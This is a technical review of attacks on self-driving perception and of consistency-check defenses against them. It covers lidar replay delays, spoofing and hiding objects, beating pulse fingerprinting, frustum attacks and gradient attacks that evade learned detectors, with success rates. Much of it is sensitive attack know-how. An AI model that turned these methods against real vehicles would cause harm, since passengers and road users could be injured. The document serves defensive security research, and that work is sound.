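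Delaying the lidar by one frame on KITTI cut the average precision of MVXNet, a camera-lidar detector, from 84.1% to 9.7% for cars and from 87.6% to 34.2% for pedestrians. Delaying the camera alone had almost no effect. BEVFusion, a newer detector tested on nuScenes, fell from 88.8% to 30.5% for cars when the lidar was one frame late, and to 9.6% when both sensors were one frame late.

Strict scoring probably explains part of the drop. KITTI's lidar scans 10 times per second, so a vehicle traveling at 10 meters per second moves 1 meter between scans, and a parked car ahead appears 1 meter too far away in the older scan. If the car is 4 meters long, its true box and the shifted one share 3 of the 5 meters they cover, an overlap of 0.6. KITTI's usual rule requires 0.7 for a car, so the detector gets no credit for finding it, even though placing a car 1 meter off is much less dangerous than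 missing it.

The attack can also cause crashes in simulation. Shahriar and colleagues replayed old lidar data to Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one run the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another it braked hard for a car that had already passed. They did not try the attack on a real vehicle. It requires access to the vehicle's network, which a roadside attacker with a laser doesn't have.

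### Putting images and point clouds in one space

Software can't compare an image with a point cloud number by number. Learned checks therefore pass each one through an encoder, a neural network that reduces it to a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the encoders until data from the same scene produce similar embeddings, even though they come from different sensors. A common measure of similarity between a camera embedding c and a lidar embedding l is the cosine of the angle between them:

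S = (c · l) / (|c| |l|)

The similarity S is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The check flags a pair whose similarity is too low.

This kind of training, called contrastive learning, needs examples of both matching and mismatched pairs. Developers can get both from ordinary recordings, so they don't have to collect real attacks, but they do have to choose which kind of mismatch to train the network on. *Cal or No Cal?* uses artificially miscalibrated data as the mismatched pairs, then trains a classifier on the embeddings to recognize miscalibration.

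*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach in AION, a defense against DejaVu. AION converts the features that a perception system has already extracted from each sensor into embeddings of 256 numbers. An image and a scan are a matching pair if they come from the same moment and a mismatched pair otherwise.

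Neighboring frames complicate the training, because two moments a tenth of a second apart look almost the same. If the network had to treat them as completely different, it would be learning a distinction that the data barely support. AION therefore penalizes similarity between distant frames more than similarity between close ones. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

L_pos = Σ over i (S_ii − 1)²  
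L_neg = Σ over i ≠ j λ_ij · max(0, S_ij)²  
λ_ij = tanh(|i − j| / τ)

S_ij is the similarity between the image from frame i and the scan from frame j, and τ controls how quickly the penalty grows with the time between them. With τ = 3, the penalty for a similarity of 0.8 is 0.21 if the frames are neighbors and 0.64 if they are 10 frames apart.

### Turning similarities into an alignment score

A low similarity between one image and one scan could come from glare or an unusual scene, so AION compares several recent images with several recent scans. It arranges the similarities in a grid, with one row per scan and one column per image. If the sensors are synchronized, the highest values lie on the diagonal.

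AION then uses dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences that may run at different speeds. It searches for a path from one corner of the grid to the other that collects the highest total similarity. Each step moves to the next scan, the next image or both. The best total for reaching cell (i, j) is

R(i, j) = S_ij + max(R(i−1, j−1), R(i−1, j), R(i, j−1))

Suppose the grid covers three moments, and similarity is 1 for data from the same moment and 0 otherwise. If the sensors are synchronized, the similarities along the diagonal add up to 3. If the camera is one frame late, only two pairs match (the second image with the first scan, and the third image with the second scan), so the best path adds up to 2. The further the total falls below its normal value, the higher AION's anomaly score. Because the path can bend, the same calculation works for delays that grow or vary.

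Real similarities are never exactly 0 or 1, and a path that detours through partly similar cells can gain extra points. The alarm threshold therefore has to come from measurements on unattacked data rather than from the ideal total.

### How well AION detects delays

Shahriar and colleagues report their main results as AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true positive rate against false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

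The researchers tested seven timing attacks on KITTI and nuScenes. The average AUROC was 0.949 for attacks on the camera and 0.950 for attacks on the lidar. For attacks on both sensors, they report 0.92 "on most attacks", which excludes two of the seven. The average over all seven is 0.75. The table shows the nuScenes results, with true positive rates per window of recent frames at a false positive rate below 1%.

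| Timing attack | AUROC, lidar only | AUROC, both sensors | True positive rate, lidar only | True positive rate, both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame repeated | 0.978 | 0.098 | 49.4% | 0.3% |
| Random older frames | 0.958 | 0.939 | 34.9% | 36.9% |
| Varying delay | 0.928 | 0.906 | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Frames in reverse order | 0.955 | 0.510 | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| Short, repeated freezes | 0.951 | 0.937 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
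| Steadily growing delay | 0.950 | 0.943 | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| Delays from a busy processor | 0.952 | 0.937 | 37.3% | 35.8% |

The true positive rates are much less impressive than the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.95 averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause constant false alarms. With the threshold set above the scores of 99% of normal windows, the detector missed about two-thirds of the attacked ones. At that threshold, a system that checks 10 windows per second would still raise a false alarm about every 10 seconds.

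The share of attacks that AION flags at least once should be higher than these rates, because each attack covers several windows and some are only slightly misaligned. The researchers call the rates preliminary, and one of them can't be right. For frames in reverse order on both KITTI sensors, they report a true positive rate of 100% at a false positive rate below 1%, which would imply an AUROC of at least 0.99, but they report an AUROC of 0.52.

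AION fails when the attacker freezes both sensors at the same moment. The old image matches the old scan perfectly, so the attacked windows look more consistent than normal ones, which is why the AUROC is far below 0.5. AION can't treat a perfect match as suspicious, because a vehicle waiting at an empty intersection produces the same pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding data from motion sensors. The system could then detect a problem when the wheels are turning but the camera and lidar both record a motionless scene.

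AION did better overall than two simpler methods, one that looked for irregular timestamps and one that measured the correlation between camera and lidar features. It is also fast, at about 3.3 milliseconds per check on a 2018 graphics card. But the researchers tested it only on timing attacks. An embedding of a whole scene, like the disparity score for a whole image, would probably change very little if an attacker added a ghost of 200 points.

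### Overlapping cameras

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, built a detector that uses only cameras. It takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, a twentieth of a second apart. One part of the network compares the cameras with each other, and another compares the two moments. AD² doesn't measure a distance between embeddings. It is a classifier that labels the newer images as normal or as one of three attacks:

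- sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabilizer and blur the picture
- electromagnetic interference that adds colored stripes
- small digital changes that make detectors report ghost objects

In the Carla simulator, an attack that blurred every frame cut the driving score of Transfuser, a network that drives directly from sensor data, from 100 to 0.13. Blurring one frame in 11, about twice per second, still cut it to 36.

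AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. The test used a different route from training, but the same simulator and the same three attacks. Only 1,780 of the test samples were normal, so, as with GhostBusters, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600 even though there were no false alarms.

The result also doesn't show that AD² relies on consistency. The attacks altered all three cameras, so the blurred or striped images could still be consistent with each other, and the network may have learned only to recognize blur and stripes. CyberDet, an earlier detector without AD²'s consistency modules, classified 98.1% of the samples correctly.

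### Two tasks on one image

A mismatch can also appear between two networks that process the same camera image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, with an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object. An attack that adds calculated noise to the image usually affects the two networks differently.

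Both networks are learned, but the comparison is a fixed rule that matches detections by label and overlap, like the box matching between camera and lidar. If the detector finds N_det objects, the segmentation network finds N_seg and M of them match, the consistency score simplifies to

C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

If the detector finds 10 objects and the segmentation network finds 8, with 7 matches, C is 0.78. If noise then makes the detector report 40 objects, only 2 of which match, C falls to 0.08.

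Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 images from BDD100K. Every pair had an AUROC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. The best pairs combined networks with similar designs. Noise made to fool one network also fooled the other, but the two then detected false objects in different numbers and sizes. When the designs differed, the noise often fooled only one network, so the score fell less.

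This score also covers the whole image, so an attack on a single object barely changes it. Suppose both networks normally find the same 10 objects and an attacker hides one pedestrian from the detector. C is then 18/19, or 0.95, above the average of 0.91 that Chen and colleagues measured on clean images for one pair of networks. Even so, in a road test with a printed stop sign designed to fool the detector, the segmentation network still recognized the sign at 20 and 25 meters, and the system logged the attack.

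### Learning only what is normal

AD² must be trained on examples of the attacks it is meant to detect, so it may miss new ones. Anomaly detectors avoid this problem by training only on normal data. A common type is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar data less accurately than data resembling its training examples, so a large reconstruction error may indicate an attack.

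SCEME, a 2020 defense for camera detectors, uses autoencoders to check whether each detected object fits its context. It summarizes how the object relates to the other objects and the background, then feeds the summary to an autoencoder trained on normal examples of that class. A speed limit sign in the middle of an intersection, for example, would produce a large reconstruction error. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *ADC* that SCEME's AUROC was over 0.95 against several attacks. But Shahriar and colleagues argue that a context check like SCEME would miss the DejaVu attack, because an old lidar scan or image still shows a normal street.

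Sahu and colleagues tried another method of this type, kernel principal component analysis, which learns the main patterns of variation in normal data. It caught every blurred image without a false alarm, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than guessing, on the digital ghost attack and about 0.63 on electromagnetic interference. An attack can be very harmful to a driving system while changing the image less than ordinary variation in light and scenery.

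Some systems described as anomaly detection also train on attack data. Abrar and Hariri (2023), in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, blinded the depth camera of a small robot car with a laser and trained classifiers on both normal and attacked driving. They report a false positive rate of 3.98% per sample with no missed attacks, but they chose the threshold on the same data they used to measure those rates. In cross-validation on held-out data, their best classifier had a precision of 80.1% and caught 89.4% of attacked samples, which implies a false positive rate of about 22%.

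### Attacking the detector itself

An attacker who has a copy of a neural network can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the output. The attacker can use the gradient to adjust the image repeatedly, pushing the output toward a chosen value. If the defense is also a neural network, the attacker can include its anomaly score in the same calculation and look for an image that both fools the perception system and passes the check.

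Yin and colleagues did this to SCEME. They first changed the image until the detector gave the wrong label. They calculated which context summary the autoencoders would accept, then changed the image further until it produced that summary and still got the wrong label. In most of their experiments, the altered images fooled the detector over 85% of the time and got past SCEME over 80% of the time. The images were everyday photographs, not driving scenes, but the method doesn't depend on what the images show.

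Chen and colleagues attacked their own defense, and it held up better. Noise aimed at both networks at once raised the consistency score from about 0.1 to 0.34, and noise also optimized for agreement between them raised it to 0.52. The defense still had an AUROC of 0.95 against the stronger attack. But that attack measured agreement between the networks' preliminary detections rather than the consistency score itself, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better formula might make it more effective. The attack was also designed to ruin detections across the whole image. An attacker who wanted to hide one pedestrian from both networks would have much less to coordinate, and if everything else still matched, C would be 1.

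Neither Sahu and colleagues nor Abrar and Hariri tested an adaptive attacker. Sahu and colleagues argue that such an attacker would need extremely precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would disrupt. This argument is reasonable for the two attacks on camera hardware but doesn't apply to the digital one, where the attacker sets the pixel values directly.

Shahriar and colleagues did not test a gradient attack on AION, but research on other systems suggests that the shared embedding space would be a natural target. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) describes small changes to an image or sound that move its embedding next to that of something unrelated in another modality. The attack worked on several general-purpose models, including Amazon's Titan, whose internals the attackers could not access. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) explains that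 the attacker maximizes cosine similarity, which AION also uses to compare camera and lidar, and that changes calculated for one encoder often work on others. An attacker could therefore send an old lidar scan and alter the current image slightly so that the two appear to match.

Such an attack would be harder to carry out on a vehicle than on a general-purpose model. The altered image would have to match several recent scans in the right order and still mislead the fusion software. The attacker would also need to change image data inside the vehicle, though some versions of DejaVu already assume enough access to send false sensor messages. An attacker can avoid all of this work by freezing both sensors, which also gets past AION.

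### Unfamiliar roads and weather

A learned detector can also raise a false alarm when the data differ from its training examples. Fog, snow or a new camera can lower the similarity between an image and the matching scan just as a delay would. AION reduces this problem by rescaling each grid of similarities to run from 0 to 1, so a scene with low similarities throughout doesn't automatically raise an alarm. But rescaling also magnifies small differences. If the vehicle is standing still and every cell has nearly the same value, noise could determine where the highest values appear.

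AION's similar results on KITTI and nuScenes show that the method works with two different sets of sensors. They don't show how a trained detector performs in a new city, because the researchers trained a separate version for each dataset. A stronger test would be to train AION on nuScenes data from Boston and run it on data from Singapore, or to train it in dry weather and run it in rain. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) still lists performance under unfamiliar sensor disturbances and the computing time needed for continuous consistency checks as questions for future research.

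## How much can an attacker inject into a real lidar?

Most tests of lidar checks, including those of CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and ADoPT, used simulated ghosts of at most 200 points. That limit comes from the equipment that Sun and colleagues tested on a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar with 16 laser channels. Hau and colleagues used the same limit for Shadow-Catcher and kept all the points within a horizontal angle of 10°.

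Spoofing equipment improved quickly between 2015 and 2020. In 2015, researchers injected at least 200 points by sending a lidar's own pulses back to it, but this method could not place an object closer to the vehicle than the spoofer. In 2017, another team removed that limit by timing its pulses to the lidar's scan, though it injected only about 10 points. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) widened the attack to 8° horizontally. Some later papers report that it injected 60 points, and others report 100. In 2020, an attack reached 200 points.

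Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, then injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80° of the same lidar model's field of view. In their indoor tests, the number fell only slightly with distance, from 6,523 points at 2 meters to 6,131 at 10 meters.

### Replacing almost every point

Because each spoofed point replaces a real one, an attacker can inject only as many points as the lidar measures. The published figures imply that the VLP-16 records about 80 points per degree of horizontal view, or 800 in 10°. An attacker who could spoof 200 points controlled a quarter of those 800. The newer spoofer controlled 98.5% of the points across 83°.

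This removes most of the evidence that the shadow checks use. In the earlier CARLO example, 2,000 pulses pointed at a box 6 meters away. If an attacker replaced 98.5% of the echoes with points on a ghost car's surface, at most 30 echoes could come from behind the box, so CARLO's laser-penetration ratio would be at most 0.015, compared with 0.03 for the real car. The ghost would also have a realistic shadow. Hau and colleagues anticipated this case and wrote that if an attacker could match the lidar's point density, "no defense would be viable".

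Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues conclude that CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher depend on an assumption that no longer holds. They base this on their measurements and did not test the three defenses against the new spoofer. The nine lidars they studied did not include the denser 64-channel model used to record KITTI, on which an attacker would have to replace more points.

Even a ghost with enough points copies a car imperfectly. Each point was off by about 10 centimeters, and the whole ghost shifted toward or away from the lidar by about 35 centimeters between frames. At 10 frames per second, errors of that size would make a stationary ghost's calculated speed fluctuate by about 5 meters per second. A motion check could look for this fluctuation, but a tracker with the 1.5-meter gate from the earlier example would usually still accept the ghost as one object.

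Brightness may also help reveal injected points. Sako, Sato and colleagues (2024) observed in *Intensity-Aware Chosen Pattern Injection LiDAR Spoofing Attack* that these points tend to be unnaturally bright compared with those from real objects. But their poster presents an attack that takes brightness into account, so this clue may become unreliable. Hau and colleagues' warning applies only to the point cloud, though, so the camera image can still contradict the ghost.

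### Why newer lidars are harder to fool

To draw a car in the point cloud, an attacker has to know exactly when the lidar fires each pulse. Many newer lidars vary that timing at random, originally to avoid interference from other lidars. The lidar calculates distance as

d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the delay between firing a pulse and receiving an echo. For a ghost 15 meters away, the attacker's pulse has to arrive 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. If the lidar fires 20 nanoseconds earlier than the attacker expected, the delay becomes 120 nanoseconds and the point lands at 18 meters. Each point gets a different random error, so the ghost loses its shape.

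Other lidars use pulse fingerprinting. They send two pulses with a varying gap between them and accept an echo only if it has the same gap. An attacker who doesn't know the gap can match it only by chance.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured injection on seven lidars. These are the results for five of them, leaving out a short-range sensor and one whose wavelength didn't match the test laser:

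| Lidar | Relevant feature | Points injected | Share of points in the attacked angle | Could the attacker choose the shape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 98.5% | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 82.9% | No, points came in pairs at equal distances |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 79.9% | No |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 19.4% | No |
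| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% | No |

The attacker could inject a chosen shape into only one lidar, the VLP-16. The Horizon received far more false points, but at random distances.

The researchers added simulated errors to ghosts in KITTI scenes to test whether detectors would still report a car. Without random timing, the ghosts fooled a version of PointPillars trained on KITTI every time. With the Helios's timing, they fooled it 2% of the time and SECOND 54% of the time. Ghosts with this timing still fooled versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and Lyft data every time, probably because those versions had learned to report a car from as few as 10 points.

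These figures are approximate. The researchers counted any overlap between a detection and the intended ghost as a success, which favors the attacker. But they may have overstated the Helios's protection, because they simulated an error of 1.5 meters, while the 5-nanosecond variation they measured corresponds to 0.75 meters by the formula above.

Fingerprinting did little to stop ghosts in the simulation. It left the attacker about 100 randomly chosen points, and thinning the ghosts to that number lowered the success rate by only 3% on average. Fingerprinting was much better at preventing object hiding, because removing 100 points from a nearby car leaves enough for the detector to find the car.

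Random timing is less useful against attacks that hide a car, because the attacker only needs to overwrite the real points and doesn't need to control where the false ones land. In a driving simulator, a vehicle approached a stopped sedan at 40 km/h. The vehicle crashed in all 10 trials with the Helios when the attack began 17 or more meters from the sedan, but never crashed with the fingerprinted XT32.

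Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) later overcame fingerprinting in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* by firing pulses so rapidly that some matched the gap by chance. Within a window 20° wide and 16° tall, they removed 96% of the XT32's points and all the points from the Hesai AT128, another fingerprinted lidar. In an outdoor test with the XT32, a detector missed a parked car 12 meters away 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

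Manufacturers could make fingerprints more complex by sending more pulses per measurement, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. If N pulses share that power, the lidar's range falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so using four pulses instead of one would halve the range. Random timing doesn't shorten the range, and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues recommend it for all future lidars.

### From edited recordings to the road

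Evidence about lidar spoofing comes from three kinds of test. Adding ghosts to recorded scans shows how a detector or check responds to a given set of points, but not whether anyone could inject them. Firing a laser at a stationary lidar shows what the equipment can do under good conditions. Only a test on a moving vehicle shows how hard it is to keep the laser on a small, distant target. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware inside lidars, lists precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact as the main obstacles for attackers outside the vehicle.

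Earlier tests on moving vehicles had reached only about 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a car driving at up to 60 km/h on a private road, starting from about 110 meters away. They injected a ghost wall into the scans of a VLP-32c, an older lidar without random timing. The last column gives an estimate of the share of the lidar's points they replaced in that part of its view, based on the 160 points per degree implied by the stationary tests.

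| Distance to the ghost wall (m) | Average points injected | Width of the wall | Estimated share of points replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 410 | 4.7° | 55% |
| 10–20 | 676 | 6.6° | 64% |
| 20–30 | 1,016 | 10.4° | 61% |
| 30–40 | 897 | 10.2° | 55% |
| 40–50 | 623 | 8.1° | 48% |
| 50–60 | 248 | 3.1° | 50% |

On the road, the attacker injected up to five times as many points as most checks were designed for, but only about a tenth of the 9,711 injected into a stationary lidar of the same model. The difference may be partly due to the size of the wall the attacker chose to inject.

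The share of points matters more for CARLO than the total number. If 39% of the pulses aimed at the wall still returned from behind it, the laser-penetration ratio would be 0.39, far above the real car's 0.03 in the example. Some of those pulses probably passed above or below the wall, which would lower the ratio. The researchers didn't run CARLO or any other shadow check on these scans, so it is unclear how well such a check would work. Their results still suggest that a ghost is easier to expose on the road than on the test bench.

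Hiding worked better at speed. When the car used a Livox Horizon, a lidar with random timing, and drove at 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 meters away. That is roughly the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time.

Against the fingerprinted AT128 at 60 km/h, the reported attack success rate was 100% beyond 40 meters and 50% between 20 and 30 meters. But the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time in the closer range even without an attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there. The effect was clear beyond 50 meters, where the detector found the pedestrian every time without an attack.

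In a separate test, the researchers attacked a small vehicle driving itself with Autoware. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a ghost wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. At 5 km/h, it drove into an inflatable car. Without the attack, it had stopped 7 meters short of the car. Both attack runs used the older VLP-32c and software that grouped nearby lidar points into obstacles. They don't show how a commercial robotaxi with its own lidars and several kinds of sensor would respond.

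Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about practical impact than the bench results alone suggest, citing the limited number of points, the narrow angles and the protections in newer lidars. The road tests support this caution for ghosts, since injection required a lidar with predictable timing, but support it less strongly for hidden objects.

### Looking for the attack inside the lidar

A point cloud contains only part of what a lidar measures. After each pulse, the sensor records the full waveform, which is how the incoming light varies over time. It usually turns the strongest peak into a point and discards the rest. An attacker's pulses can leave traces in the discarded data even if the resulting points look real.

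*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal paper by the same nine researchers who ran the road tests, covers both the attacks and a way to detect them by analyzing the lidar's raw waveform. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, call this approach effective but note that most commercial lidars don't give users access to the waveform. A carmaker would need the lidar's manufacturer either to provide that data or to run the detector inside the sensor.

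In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the hidden objects. Many modern lidars fire several lasers at once, each with its own receiver. Real echoes differ between receivers because the lasers hit different places. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so all the receivers record the same false pulses. Comparing the receivers' signals is a consistency check within one sensor.

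Subtracting what the receivers had in common left some false pulses and removed real echoes, so the researchers instead trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to mark the false pulses. The system erases those and builds the point cloud from the strongest remaining peaks. On a production-ready lidar developed with a major supplier, it recovered 92% of hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% while driving, even though the network was trained only on synthetic data.

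These tests covered jamming, in which an attacker floods the lidar with pulses to hide objects. They didn't cover carefully shaped ghosts. Comparing receivers also wouldn't protect the VLP-16, the lidar most vulnerable to realistic ghosts, because it fires one laser at a time.

Injected points can do harm without forming an object. Many vehicles work out their position by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones, and false points can distort the match. In road tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of at least 4.2 meters, more than a lane's width, in three common positioning methods. Earlier attacks of this kind depended on places with few distinctive features, but an attack by Nagata and colleagues also worked in cities and indoors.

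Their defense compares the motion calculated from lidar with the motion measured by inertial sensors and wheel rotation:

D = w_direction · E_direction + w_speed · E_speed

The two E terms measure the disagreement in direction and speed, and the weights w come from simulations. If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle stops using lidar for positioning and relies on the other sensors until the attack ends. The check detected attacks with over 90% accuracy. Replacing every lidar point would not alter the inertial readings, so the check doesn't depend on the attacker being limited to a number of points such as 200. But it protects only the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so a ghost car that left this estimate unchanged would not raise an alarm.

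## What happens when the attacker makes the sensors agree?

A ghost car in an empty lane contradicts the camera image, no matter how many lidar points it has. An attacker can avoid this by placing the ghost in line with a real car, so that the false points fall inside the box that the camera software draws around that car. Hallyburton and colleagues introduced this method, the frustum attack, in the study where they retested CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher.

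A camera box gives an object's direction but not its distance, so a lidar object 20 meters away and one 30 meters away can both match it. The attacker can put the laser on a taller vehicle on the far side of the real car and aim it over the car's roof at the approaching lidar. The false points then lie in roughly the same direction as the car, so the attacker only has to time the pulses. Delaying them by 67 nanoseconds moves the false object from 20 meters to 30.

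A ghost in front of the real car can make the vehicle brake needlessly. A ghost behind it can be more dangerous because some fusion software, including Frustum PointNet, reports only one 3D object per camera box, so the ghost can replace the real car. In one KITTI scene, a real car 25 meters away had returned 238 lidar points. Adding 20 false points about 7 meters behind it made Frustum PointNet report the car at the ghost's position. A vehicle relying on that output would have about 7 meters less room than its software calculated.

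### How often the attack worked in simulation

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million frustum attacks on seven detectors, three that use only lidar and four that also use a camera. For each car in KITTI's validation data that the detector normally found, they placed ghosts of 2 to 200 points at positions from 10 meters in front of the car to 30 meters behind it. They tested an eighth system, Baidu's Apollo, separately in a driving simulator.

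For nearly 100% of real cars 15 to 40 meters away, at least one combination of point count and distance produced a ghost, whichever detector was used. This figure counts a car as vulnerable even if only one of many attempts worked, so it is not an attack success rate. A roadside attacker can't try every combination on the same frame. But the attack needs little equipment. The smallest number of points that worked was below 20 on average for nearly all the detectors, and using more than 60 added little. At 35 meters, a well-chosen ghost also made every detector except EPNet miss about half of the real cars.

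Ghosts very close to the real car usually failed, because the detectors merged the two into one object. The attacker therefore has to place the ghost some distance from the real car, and a range check can measure that distance.

Random clusters of points worked about as well as clusters copied from real cars, so the attacker doesn't need to reproduce a car's shape. But the random clusters had a standard deviation of 50 centimeters from side to side and only 10 centimeters in range. A lidar with random pulse timing could scatter the points by a meter or so in range, so this result doesn't show that the attack would work on newer lidars.

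### Why earlier defenses let these ghosts through

To test the defenses, the researchers placed ghosts 5 to 16 meters behind real cars. Between 92.3% and 100% of the attacks still succeeded against CARLO, depending on the detector, compared with the 90.3% mentioned earlier for SVF. With Shadow-Catcher, 57.8% to 91.0% succeeded across five detectors. The attacks it caught are weak evidence that it works, because it also rejected most real objects.

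CARLO looks for pulses that pass through a detected box, but here the real car has already blocked most of them. SVF has a similar problem because, from the lidar's viewpoint, a few points behind a real car look like a second car partly hidden by the first.

The published percentages apply only to ghosts behind a real car. CARLO should do better against a ghost in front of one, which these tests left out. An average KITTI car 10 to 15 meters away returns 865 points. If an attacker put a 200-point ghost there, up to 665 pulses would pass through it and hit the real car or the road behind. The laser-penetration ratio could reach 0.77, compared with 0.03 for the real car in the earlier example.

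The researchers argue that LIFE would also fail, though they did not test it, and they give a reason for each of its three comparisons. Object matching projects lidar objects into the image, where the ghost and the real car coincide. The corresponding point method tests only a small set of image features, and there are none where the ghost lies. The prediction method also makes its comparison in the image plane. The team's project page, Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the other three defenses as beaten and LIFE only as likely to be.

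The argument about the corresponding point method assumes that most of the real car's lidar points remain. An attacker with a newer spoofer might move nearly all of them. LIFE's stereo cameras would still place the car's edges and corners at 20 meters, where the lidar no longer had any points.

### From a false detection to a false track

A single false detection may not change how the vehicle drives, so Hallyburton and colleagues also attacked a tracker. The tracker, a Kalman filter with the 99% gate described earlier, received five detections per second from Frustum PointNet.

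In the first case, a real car stood 35 meters away across an intersection. The attacker injected ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds, which started behind the car and accelerated toward the vehicle. Frustum PointNet detected eight of the ten clusters as a car, and the tracker accepted those detections. The resulting track predicted a collision in just over a second.

The gate offers little protection against motion this smooth. If a ghost accelerates at 5 meters per second squared, each new position is only 0.2 meters from a constant-speed prediction, well within the 1.5-meter gate from the earlier example. Yet after two seconds the ghost has moved 10 meters and is approaching at 10 meters per second.

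In the second case, the vehicle was following a real car on a highway at 25 meters per second. Five injections in one second shifted the car's established track backward until the car seemed to be pulling away. Adaptive cruise control would respond by speeding up toward the real car.

The researchers recorded a simulated drive, added false points to the recording and ran Apollo on it. When they replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator, the vehicle braked hard and stopped in its lane. These are individual scenes that illustrate what can go wrong, so 8 out of 10 is not a general success rate for attacks on trackers.

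The physical test was more limited. The researchers used a Velodyne VLP-16, the older lidar that is easiest to spoof, and moved a cluster of false points smoothly toward and away from a real car. The car moved in some runs, but the lidar and the spoofer always stood still. On the road, an attacker would have to keep the laser aimed at a moving lidar and keep the false points in line with a third vehicle.

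Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, sees little risk of someone setting up lasers to trick passing cars on a highway. In the Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), an article about the study, he says the risk is much higher in military settings, or if hackers could create the false points without lasers.

### What the size of the image reveals

The ghost and the camera box agree on direction, but the box also has a height, and a car of known height appears smaller when it is farther away:

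h = f · H / z

Here h is the height of the box in pixels, f the focal length, H the height of the car and z its distance. With a focal length of 720 pixels, about that of KITTI's cameras, a car 1.5 meters tall is 54 pixels high at 20 meters and 36 pixels high at 30 meters. If the lidar places the car at 30 meters but the box is still 54 pixels high, the car would have to be 2.25 meters tall. Few cars are that tall, so the sensors don't fully agree.

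The normal variation in car heights limits how far an attacker can move the ghost before its size looks wrong. Suppose most cars are between 1.4 and 1.9 meters tall. A 54-pixel box then fits any distance from 18.7 to 25.3 meters. If the real car is 1.5 meters tall and 20 meters away, the attacker can make it seem up to 5.3 meters farther away but only 1.3 meters closer. An attacker who wants the car to seem closer can choose a taller one. A 1.9-meter SUV at 20 meters could pass for a 1.4-meter sedan at 14.7 meters.

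These margins grow in proportion to distance. The table applies the formula to the four ghost positions from the defense tests, for a real car 1.5 meters tall. Each entry is the height the car would need if the ghost's distance were correct.

| Distance to the real car | Ghost 5 m behind | 9 m behind | 12 m behind | 16 m behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 1.88 m | 2.18 m | 2.40 m | 2.70 m |
| 40 m | 1.69 m | 1.84 m | 1.95 m | 2.10 m |
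| 60 m | 1.63 m | 1.73 m | 1.80 m | 1.90 m |

With a limit of 1.9 meters, the check would catch three of the four ghosts at 20 meters, two at 40 meters and none at 60 meters. It would be weaker if the camera software didn't distinguish cars from vans. It would also be weaker for pedestrians, because a child can be half the height of an adult.

Measurement errors widen the margins further. *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used the same formula to estimate distance and found that a 10-centimeter error in an object's height could shift the estimate by as much as 4 meters. The formula gives that shift for a 1.5-meter-tall car at 60 meters. At that distance the car is only 18 pixels high, so a box that is one pixel too short adds about 3 more meters.

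*Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a more systematic error. The height of the box in the camera image gives the distance to the car's nearest visible surface, not to its center. For a 4-meter car seen from behind, comparing that distance with the distance to the center of the lidar box would create a false difference of 2 meters. The check should use the near side of the lidar box and skip partly hidden cars, because their image boxes are too short.

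The check becomes much more sensitive when it compares successive frames, because the car's unknown height cancels out:

h₁ / h₂ = z₂ / z₁

If a lidar track moves from 20 to 25 meters, the camera box should shrink from 54 to 43 pixels. A box that stays at 54 pixels shows that the motion is false, even though a ghost at 25 meters would pass the single-frame check. Both tracking attacks would leave this kind of contradiction.

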